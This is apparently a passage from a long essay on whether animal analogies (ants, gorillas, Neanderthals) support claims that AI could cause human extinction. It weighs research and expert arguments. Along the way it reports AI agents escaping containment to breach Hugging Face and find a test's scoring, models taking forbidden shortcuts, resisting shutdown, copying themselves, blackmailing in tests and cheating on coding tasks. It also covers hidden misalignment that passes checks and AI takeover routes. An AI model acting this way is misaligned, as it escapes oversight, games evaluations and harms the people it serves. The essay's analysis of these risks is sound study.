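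The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several service credentials, according to an early account by the news site The Record. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models, public datasets or software supply chain. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a later summary, says that the intrusion went further than five datasets. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four accounts at four other online services. They were active in Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, until the company cut off their access on 13 July. It then replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

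The incident counts against Callahan's picture of a prisoner who can do nothing, because the agents escaped their confinement and cooperated without human accomplices. It also weakens Richards and colleagues' hope for checkpoints, since a company that was testing for hacking failed to contain it. But the agents reached only data, accounts and computers, which gave them no way to make a chip or repair a power station, and people were able to shut them out. An AI trying to take over might have hidden better, so the incident is a poor guide to how long such an attempt would last.

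### Destroying and running

Destroying something usually takes less control than running it. A saboteur can wreck a power station without knowing how to operate one, and an AI that wanted people dead would not have to manage their economy first. Richards and colleagues' argument from dependence applies only to an AI that plans to outlast people and understands that it needs them. It does not apply to an AI that makes a fatal mistake, follows the orders of a suicidal group, or has no reason to preserve itself, like the one Conitzer imagined.

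Callahan doubts that intelligence would be enough even for destruction. He argues that NATO must have wanted for at least sixty years to disable its enemies' nuclear weapons by hacking, and that with all its resources it has apparently never managed to. Outsiders can't be sure of this, because a government that had succeeded would keep it secret. Richards and colleagues agree that an AI with autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction could kill enormous numbers of people. They add that a much less intelligent AI with the same control would also be dangerous, and that governments can refuse to build such systems.

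Extinction also requires far more than mass killing. Eight billion people live across every continent and on remote islands, and a war or blackout that killed most of them would leave survivors who could recover. The last survivors would be the hardest to find, as Knipling noted of the last screwworms. An AI that had destroyed the economy would have to hunt them with whatever machines and electricity remained. If it kept the economy running instead, it would need automated mines, factories and power stations that don't yet exist.

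An AI could permanently take control from people more easily than it could cause their extinction, because people could go on doing the physical work. Miners, electricians and chip engineers already follow instructions from managers they have never met, and an AI that had taken over the management could leave them in their jobs. It would need few robots of its own, but it would need those people to keep obeying, and they could refuse as long as the work depended on them.

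## Whether an AI would treat humans as humans treat insects

An AI that no longer depended on human workers might still leave people alone, or even look after them. The fourth premise, disregard, is that it would do neither and would care as little about people as people care about insects. The comparisons support this premise mainly with the example of how people treat ants, which is weak support if an AI would relate to people differently than people relate to ants.

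### Who made whom

The most obvious difference is that people are making the AI. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of how they build intelligent machines. Developers choose the training data, reward the behaviour they like, test the result and can retrain it. A 2026 essay in the online magazine Persuasion likewise claims that an AI's goals do not arise independently of people. Dog breeders have shaped dogs' temperaments in a similar way, which makes it appealing to compare AI with a golden retriever instead of a gorilla.

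Carlsmith thinks this difference matters more than his doubts about chimpanzees and mice, but he doesn't find it decisive, because developers can choose an AI's training and still not get the goals they intended. Suppose they train an AI to find the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI may learn to look for green arrows instead. Both goals produce the same behaviour in those mazes, so the developers won't notice until they use a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Carlsmith's larger example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception.

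A well-documented example in language models is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour also changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming examples whose code had security flaws the user hadn't asked for. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humanity, although the extra training contained nothing like it. The wider effect disappeared in a control experiment where users asked for flawed code for a computer security class, which shows that the flawed code alone was not enough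 to cause it.

Common repairs can hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment*, an April 2026 follow-up, examined three: mixing in harmless data, adding harmless training afterwards, and adding an instruction that made the bad behaviour look acceptable. It reports that models could then pass ordinary checks but behaved badly again when a question contained cues from the original training. A developer relying on those checks could release the model without noticing the problem.

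*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. It reports that the closer a question was to the bad training examples in the original model's representations, the worse the retrained model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and "evilness" was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Developers could use this to decide where to look for bad answers, but only if they knew which training examples were bad, as Betley's team did because it had chosen them.

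The Persuasion essay's claim is true of these models, since their bad answers came from training data that people wrote or selected. But nobody at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to recommend enslaving humanity. People have far more influence over an AI's motives than apes had over ours, though so far they do not control those motives. The experiments mostly measured answers to questions, and a model that gives a bad answer may not act on it.

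### The wish to dominate

In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), Pinker regards goals as separate from intelligence. He compares the fear of AI to worrying that jets, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. In his view, human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that gladly cook themselves for people to eat. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

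Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador take the same view in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive to dominate is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence.

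This is good evidence that a mind can be intelligent without wanting to rule anyone. But it could still do harm, as people who build on an ant heap harm the ants without wanting to rule them. Jets don't hunt cattle, but they do kill birds that get in their way. Carlsmith replies to Pinker and LeCun that the argument for AIs seeking power rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any objective, and not on the fact that humans seek power. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simple AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Nobody had tried to discourage this, so the experiment can't show how hard it would be to prevent.

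AI may also not have escaped selection altogether, a question that *The selfish machine* raises. Companies keep the models that customers like and drop the others, so a model can benefit from being liked without wanting to be kept. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent may not seek power even if power would help it reach its goals. An agent that does seek some power may not seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument from instrumental convergence works only if an AI cares so little about the consequences that it would accept disempowering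 humanity to reach its goals. A slightly misaligned AI, such as one that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, would probably not go that far.

Carlsmith answers that people's restraint depends partly on how much effort it would take to gain power. Most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A very capable AI might be able to gain power with as little effort. Thorstad's scruples would still stop him from picking up the cheque if doing so hurt someone, so the two philosophers disagree mostly about whether an AI would have scruples that strong.

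Thorstad offers some evidence that an AI might not treat humans this way. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Pinker similarly argues that interpreting what people mean is part of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine would not misread an instruction so badly. Carlsmith also expects advanced AI to understand what people want, but he worries that it won't pursue it.

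*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten AI models behave when breaking a rule would help. It used seven simulated office jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run out. The model can request more money or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. That total includes runs in which the shortcut was allowed.

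| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The models took shortcuts mostly when the shortcuts were useful, as instrumental convergence would predict, and dramatic language about the stakes made no difference. The researchers checked the records and confirmed that the model was trying to complete the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 69 of those, the model had first opened the relevant policy or a similar document. This supports Carlsmith's distinction between understanding and pursuing, although a model can open a document without understanding it.

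Other results support Thorstad's view. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. When the official route to a bigger budget was blocked, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a small follow-up with that route blocked, reminding the Gemini models of the policy cut their shortcuts from 13 runs in 18 to 4. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent planning against users.

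Other tests have produced more alarming behaviour, with AI agents resisting deactivation or trying to copy themselves to other machines. Chin (2026) reviews these experiments in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* and attributes the behaviour to the pursuit of goals rather than a survival instinct. The experiments used adversarial settings, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite later work that traced much of the resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss because it involved real systems. Its apparent motive was to find out how a test was scored, which does not require a wish to dominate anyone.

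Pinker and LeCun are therefore probably right about instinct, but conflict can arise without it. The evidence shows nothing close to the total unconcern that Thorstad says the argument requires.

### Paying the ants

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with us often hear that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace argued in 2023 that this reply is wrong about why we don't. We could kill the ants in a house or take their crumbs, but we can't force them to work for us, and some of their work would be worth trading for. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, find leaks and smoke behind walls, carry glue to a crack, drive other insects off crops, or tunnel under a garden so that nobody had to dig it up to lay a pipe. They could also leave our houses when asked.

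She estimates the cost of paying ants to sweep a cafeteria floor. If an ant eats 2 milligrams a day, a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which is about $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5 to make the work more attractive than foraging. A colony of meat ants might take three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs, so the ants could sweep the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

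Her figures aren't quite consistent, since ants that ate 2 kilograms a day would hardly take three weeks to eat a carcass weighing less than 2 kilograms. Either the colony has far fewer than a million ants or each ant eats less than she assumed. In both cases the colony would need less food than she estimated, so her conclusion still holds.

Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Even an offer as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides. AI and people can communicate, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would not exist between them. She adds that an AI wouldn't need to explain its most advanced ideas to us to make a deal, just as we wouldn't need to explain plumbing to an ant.

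Grace's argument weakens the ant comparison considerably, but being able to communicate doesn't guarantee humans a good deal. People and dogs understand each other fairly well, yet a film dog can earn her trainer a fortune and get only biscuits in return, and if people want a more obedient dog, they breed one. Grace also concedes that humans may eventually be worse placed than ants in one respect, because ants can do many things that people can't, whereas an AI might one day do everything people can.

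### What a person costs to keep

Economists usually point to comparative advantage to show that the weaker party will have something to sell, but it may not earn enough to live on. Under comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her own time is limited, but his wages may not pay for his food.

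Suppose an AI could take what it wanted by force. Let $w$ be the value to the AI of a person's work, $u$ the value to it of the resources that keep the person alive, and $c$ the cost of taking those resources. A purely self-interested AI would prefer trade as long as

$$w + c > u$$

In *AI*, Grace (2026) expects AI to make mental work far cheaper and more plentiful, which would lower $w$ for people who do it. Better robots would do the same for manual workers. The value of $u$ depends on what else the AI could do with the resources. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would produce about 20 kilowatts on average, enough to power and cool about 14 advanced AI processors. Using the land to support a person would mean giving up dozens of copies of a human-level AI, by Karnofsky's estimate of the computation each requires.

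However, an AI would have little reason to start with farmland. At the same output per hectare, solar panels covering the Sahara would produce several times as much energy as humanity now uses. An AI would take farmland only if it wanted an enormous amount of energy or was very careless about where the energy came from.

Horses show what can happen when $w$ falls below $u$. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries did the same work for less than the cost of feed and stabling. People had been able to communicate with horses well enough to work with them for thousands of years, but this didn't prevent their replacement. Horse numbers later recovered somewhat because people enjoy riding. Unlike horses, people own land and shares and can vote, so they could live on the machines' output as long as they kept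 those rights.

Competition might push even a generous AI to treat people less well. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two imaginary countries run by AI in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One provides for its people's every need. The other spends less on them and more on acquiring resources, so it should grow stronger over time. This is plausible for rivals close to war, but rich countries have supported pensioners for generations without their neighbours overrunning them. Pensioners have votes and relatives who love them. People with no economic value would also have to rely on political power or on an AI that cared about them, and whether it cared would depend on its training.

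### Living alongside a stronger party

Creatures can also avoid fights without trading. Some writers argue from nature that those with conflicting goals usually settle into a peaceful or tolerable arrangement, whether mutualism (in which both sides gain), avoidance or indifference. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. The wolves catch rodents more easily near the herd, and they may keep other predators away. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly keep apart, and people hardly ever think about plankton. Even criminal gangs seldom try to destroy every rival, because finding new customers is cheaper.

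On this view, greater capability doesn't make catastrophe more likely, because it makes every option easier. An AI strong enough to wipe people out could also find new energy sources or new ways to cooperate. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that smarter animals don't generally wipe out less intelligent ones, which gives the view some support.

But a large difference in strength undermines part of the argument. Gangs avoid all-out war because their rivals shoot back, and the wolves' restraint may depend partly on the risk that angry adult monkeys will drive them away. In the inequality above, retaliation is a large part of $c$. If one side becomes so strong that the other can't hurt it, $c$ shrinks and one of the main reasons for avoidance disappears. Some of the cost would remain because people could hide. Mutualism is less affected, because it depends on what each side gains.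 Still, the stronger side usually sets the terms of the relationship, and even a comfortable life as a domestic animal would count as a permanent loss of control.

Counting today's peaceful relationships also makes coexistence look safer than it is, because the count leaves out extinct species such as the moa and the Rocky Mountain locust. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* cites the survival of Africa's large animals as a reason for some hope, and suggests that people could likewise adapt as AI develops. But those animals had hundreds of thousands of years to learn to fear hunters, while AI developers release new models every few months.

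Creatures are safe from a more powerful but indifferent agent only if it neither wants nor pollutes the place where they live. People don't seem to want the open ocean where plankton live, since they don't build houses there. But carbon dioxide from cars and power stations is warming and acidifying the water, even though people have no hostility toward plankton. Humans would be more exposed to an indifferent AI than plankton are to humans, because the AI would probably want the land humans live on and the electricity they use.

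### Close competitors

Some of the animals that lost most to humans were among those most like us. *The Limits to AIs* notes that at least five human species were alive 50,000 years ago, including Neanderthals and Denisovans, and that only ours remains. In its account, the others died out because they needed so many of the same things as our ancestors that there was no room left for them. It doesn't claim that our ancestors exterminated them. Chimpanzees differed enough from us to survive. Cockroaches differ even more, and the German cockroach has prospered by living in our buildings.

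If this is right, sharing needs with a stronger party is more dangerous than being much less intelligent than it. That would count against the insect comparisons, because Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and ants have almost nothing we want. But the Neanderthal evidence is less clear, because they might have died out anyway from climate and small populations, and they interbred with our ancestors, so about 2% of the DNA of most people outside Africa comes from them.

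Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made a similar argument about goals. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that if two species both want to be the dominant one, "they are going to have conflict", and that merging with AI is probably our best hope. Pinker and LeCun would reply that an AI need not want dominance. But whatever it wanted, it would need electricity, metals, land and cooling water, so it would use many of the same resources as our industry even though it doesn't eat or breathe. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, by the International Energy Agency's estimate, and people still decide how much they get. The overlap would become dangerous if AI came to need much more and people no longer controlled its supply. An AI that runs on our power grid would therefore compete with us more closely than one with its own supply in a desert.

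## What an analogy can prove and how audiences take it

An AI that competed with us for resources such as electricity would resemble the humans who replaced the Neanderthals in that one respect. Whether this is a reason to expect the AI to replace us depends on how competition for resources is connected to replacement.

### When one likeness supports another

An analogy's strength depends on whether the shared features of the source and target are relevant to the conclusion, not just on how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "is the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as" among lines. If one swan matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third, and the same is true of lines.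 Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to think that lines of the same length do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy in 1966. The source and target must resemble each other in observable ways. Within the source, the shared features must be causally related to the feature the argument carries over to the target. No one can have shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties and causes.

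These conditions would have excluded some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and a smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracts electricity, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking the twelve features to this one, but they occurred together in the laboratory, and that was enough to justify an experiment.

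Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, sets two looser conditions. First, the shared features must be clearly connected in the source to the feature the argument carries over, though the connection can be a correlation or a mathematical proof as well as a cause. Second, there must be some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

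An analogy can meet both conditions and still establish only that an idea deserves investigation. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. These similarities were a fair reason to look for life on other planets, but weak evidence that it existed. The comparisons with insects and apes easily meet this lower standard. The gorilla comparison gives someone who has never imagined living alongside a more intelligent species good reason to think about it. To support a claim that extinction is likely, an analogy needs a stronger connection between the similarities it cites and that outcome.

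### Testing the grasshopper

The grasshopper comparison starts from a wide gap in intelligence and concludes that the weaker party dies. One way to test whether the two are connected is to change one feature of the example at a time. If the builders keep their intelligence but lose their machines, they are like the person clearing a field by hand, and most of the grasshoppers survive. If the intelligence is removed but the weight remains, as in a landslide or a herd of cattle, the grasshopper is crushed as thoroughly as it would be by a digger. The gap in intelligence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to kill the grasshopper.

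A defender can reply that people have diggers because they are intelligent. That is partly true, but the connection also depends on hands, culture and large populations. This makes Bartha's second condition hard to meet, because the people an AI would threaten already own the diggers and are building the AI.

The comparison is much better support for a narrower conclusion, that a stronger party can kill a weaker one without hostility. The digger's blade goes through the soil whatever the driver feels, and the same would be true if an AI controlled the digger.

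Logic textbooks also teach that several analogies for the same conclusion are stronger than one. Adding the gorilla analogy to the grasshopper analogy doesn't strengthen the argument in this way, because the two support different premises.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued that people who discuss AI risk should largely stop relying on analogies. He listed ten examples, including Russell's comparison of AI to a superior alien species and Hinton's comparison of it to nuclear weapons. He thought the analogies showed almost nothing about how real AI systems would behave, yet left audiences feeling that they had been given a model of such a system.

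Barnett distinguishes three uses of analogy: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture, and supplying a case from a reference class, the full set of comparable cases used to calculate a base rate. He accepts the first two as long as nobody treats them as arguments. He thinks the third can be an argument, but only if the speaker looks for all the relevant cases, including those that evoke a picture the speaker doesn't want.

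Barnett's main complaint is that people choose their analogies selectively. On a podcast, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but could grow up to tear your face off. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee illustrates how an AI could turn out badly despite a careful upbringing, but denies that it shows this is likely.

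Bayes' rule shows how little a selected example is worth. Let $D$ mean that AI is dangerous and $A$ that a speaker offers a frightening comparison. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(\text{not } D \mid A)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(A \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose the speaker would find a frightening animal 90% of the time if AI were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were safe. The ratio of the two is 1.125, so a listener who started with a 10% belief that AI is dangerous should move to about 11%. If the speaker would have found one either way, the listener shouldn't move at all. This applies only to the choice of animal. If the speaker also explains why an AI would be like a chimpanzee, the listener can judge those reasons directly.

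Bartha's conditions help to choose between the chimpanzee and the retriever. A person raising a chimpanzee controls its experiences but not its genes. AI training seems closer to dog breeding, because it alters the system itself. However, an advanced AI might work out what its developers are looking for and pretend to have it, which a puppy can't do. The retriever is therefore a reasonable comparison for what developers can shape, but a poor one for what they can check. It is also less intelligent than its owner, so it provides no evidence about what an animal more intelligent than its owner would do.

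### The replies to Barnett

Commenters pointed out that Barnett's own account of the future relies on comparison. He expects AIs to be born directly into our society, fill "human-shaped holes" in it, share many of our concepts and befriend hundreds of millions of people. One commenter said this makes readers think of children, who are unlikely to grow up to kill everyone. The commenter added that it would sound alarming for AIs to be everywhere and constantly talking to us if the passage had opened by describing them as incomprehensible alien minds. Barnett replied that he had marked the passage as a picture, not an argument, and he added a paragraph to make this clearer.

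Another commenter wanted people to judge an analogy by the point it is used to make. A physics textbook may compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and it would be silly to object that a field can't tie a parcel. Similarly, future AI resembles aliens, domestic animals and today's language models in some respects and not in others. This is right and fits Bartha's conditions, which apply to an analogy together with its conclusion. But the defence only works if speakers say what their point is, and in a ten-second remark about ants they often leave listeners to work it out.

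Barnett replied that people apply a double standard. In his experience, people on LessWrong object much more when he compares AI with domestic animals than when others compare it with aliens, though nobody has ever met an alien. One defence of the alien comparison is that it conveys ignorance, so it is less likely to make anyone overconfident. Barnett doubts this, because the word "alien" makes him think of film invaders and beings that share none of our history.

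Others argued that most people need something concrete, and that if one side gives up analogies, the public will hear only the other side's, such as that pocket calculators never took over the world. One commenter suggested pairing every analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI falls between the two. This would answer much of Barnett's complaint with few drawbacks. A speaker who had to mention the golden retriever along with the chimpanzee would also need to explain how training differs from upbringing.

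### Counting the cases

When Hinton asks how often a much less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one, he is asking, at least informally, for the kind of count Barnett wants. Hinton himself named an exception at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, saying that a baby controls its mother through instincts that evolution gave her. He suggested building AI with something similar.

The table lists eight pairs, chosen to include cases that are awkward for each side. Several answers are open to dispute. The last row assumes only that physicists are better than presidents at abstract problems.

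| More intelligent party | Less intelligent party | Does the first decide whether the second survives? | Does the first mostly ignore the second's interests? | Does the second control the first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Gorillas | Yes | Partly | No |
| Humans | Pet dogs | Yes | No | No |
| Parents | Infants | Yes | No | In some ways |
| Humans | Desert locusts | No | Yes | No |
| Humans | Malaria parasites | No | Yes | No |
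| Chimpanzees | Leopards | No | Yes | No |
| Chimpanzees | Mice | No | Yes | No |
| Physicists | Presidents | No | No | Yes |

In three of the eight pairs, the more intelligent party decides whether the other survives. A defender of the animal comparisons could remove both chimpanzee rows because chimpanzees have no advanced technology, the presidents because the gap in intelligence is small, and the malaria parasite because it has no mind to outwit, though it kills about 600,000 people a year. The more intelligent party would then decide in three of the remaining four pairs, or in all four if the extinct Rocky Mountain locust replaced the desert locust.

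A sceptic could keep all eight, add rats, cockroaches, mosquitoes and influenza, none of which people have eradicated, and get three out of twelve. Each of these choices is defensible, so the figure could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, depending more on who is counting than on facts about AI.

The less intelligent party controls the other in one pair, presidents and physicists, or in two if a crying baby controls its parents, so "zero" is too low a count. Neither example is very reassuring about AI. A baby can influence its parents because they love it, and a president has power over physicists because they accept the laws and the office. An AI might not love people or accept their authority.

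The extinction argument needs one party to have power over another and to disregard the other's interests. Only the gorilla analogy comes close to meeting both conditions. Even in that case, people have cut down forests and hunted gorillas but have also paid rangers to guard them, and the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to more than 1,000.

The less intelligent party did not design the more intelligent one in any of the eight pairs. The nearest real case may be parents who raise a child more intelligent than themselves. Such children usually treat their parents well, but the gap in intelligence is small, and the child has human instincts as well as a human upbringing. Even a complete search of the kind Barnett asks for would not find a case with both a wide gap and an origin like AI's, because none is known.

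### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 with the two other founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They note that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that one of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why AI would end up with the wrong aims has a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens, and more than 1,400 words about an invented company that trains an AI called Mink. Barnett and his coauthors say the chapter presents almost no research on real models.

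To answer the objection that AI might improve slowly, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with enslaved dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however long they took to grow up. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether slow growth would make a dragon safer, because there are no dragons. They have a commercial interest in the debate, and they say themselves that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, but the dragons are a good example for their case. In Bartha's terms, the source of the analogy has no established connection between slow growth and safety to carry over to AI.

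Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence outside the parables. Their online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour in real AI systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and regular cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They say this is what one would expect if AIs had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are very human. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour. They argue that developers kept training the models until they said friendly things, so models with many different aims would all say them. They title the part about Sable *One Extinction Scenario*, presenting it as an illustration, not a forecast.

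Barnett and colleagues call this reasoning unfalsifiable. They argue by analogy that someone who brings home-made biscuits to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. Dismissing the suspicion is reasonable because we know from long experience that coworkers almost never poison each other. We have no such experience with superintelligences, so the biscuit analogy has much the same weakness as the dragon analogy.

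Barnett and colleagues' stronger objection is about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution, as Carlsmith does, though their example is a love of ice cream rather than contraception. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network. They think AI training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child usually comes to condemn it too. The analogy depends on the two mechanisms being alike, so this objection weakens it more than calling it a parable does. But the objection doesn't show that developers get what they intend, and the GPT-4o experiments with insecure code showed that they don't always.

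A commenter on the essay defended arguments that aren't backed by data, reasoning that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so a sound argument that they will appear is worth considering before anyone can observe them. That is reasonable, but a parable can't replace such an argument and can only help someone understand it.

### The reasons experts give

Animal comparisons seem to play a fairly small part when experts explain their reasons at length. In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview series that has featured many leading figures in AI.

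Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about AI's effects, and a third combined the summaries. The models then broke each guest's reasoning into conclusions and premises, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. A chain leading to a conclusion usually had four to seven premises. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% had at least one unstated premise.

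Of the 209 conclusions on existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired pessimistic chains with optimistic ones and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. They then looked for the disagreements from which the others followed. On average, about 40% of these concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values.

One pessimistic argument closely resembles the one behind the animal comparisons. In it, AI surpasses people, and because a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent beings, people cannot control it. Koçak and colleagues found six chains of reasoning of this kind, from four speakers; their counts for all pessimistic chains add up to 115. In 14 chains, 12 speakers argued that AI with the wrong aims would push humanity aside. On the optimistic side, speakers in six chains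 made Pinker and LeCun's point that AI lacks evolved drives, and speakers in three argued that control matters and intelligence doesn't.

These counts probably understate how often guests use animal comparisons. Koçak and colleagues counted kinds of reasoning rather than comparisons, and a summary may omit a comparison to ants but keep the claim it illustrated. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation, but the guests of one podcast are not a random sample of experts.

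An analogy can hide a premise. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that controlling superintelligence for ever is like building a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible. The models classified this comparison as a definition, so the chain of argument assumes the point an opponent would most want to dispute, that permanent control is impossible. Yampolskiy also gave reasons that don't depend on the analogy, such as the difficulty of keeping very complex software free of errors for a century.

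### What moves an audience

Analogies may matter more to people who hear about the subject only briefly. AI Impacts tested short written arguments on the public and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before and after reading an argument. In the largest round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it.

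*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the "second species" argument, which starts from human dominance over other animals. This argument raised participants' estimates of the risk less than did arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or the speed of change. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. Participants gave every argument, including a control argument, an average rating between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was, so the differences were modest.

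Mentioning objections may affect people's estimates more than the choice of argument does. In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up on average. The early round was small and the rounds had different participants, so this is weak evidence at most. If the effect is real, the paired analogies that Barnett's critics recommend would be fairer but would frighten people less.

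*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. People may still accept the argument for existential risk, since a person can believe something without acting on it. But the result suggests that a better animal analogy wouldn't solve campaigners' main problem, which is getting people to act.

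Specialists may not know the arguments behind the analogies either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to look them up, and a single survey can't separate these two explanations.

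Lawmakers are another audience. In a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas examined how metaphors influence technology from its invention to its regulation. He collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five categories, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* lists some of them, including AI as a "critical strategic asset", "our creation" or an "agent". A government that sees AI as a strategic asset will probably want more of it, while one that sees it as an agent may ask who is responsible for its actions. Maas warns that a badly chosen analogy can lead to ineffective or dangerous laws once it becomes established. His review is a good guide to the comparisons people use and how they could matter, but it doesn't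 measure how much they change anyone's mind.

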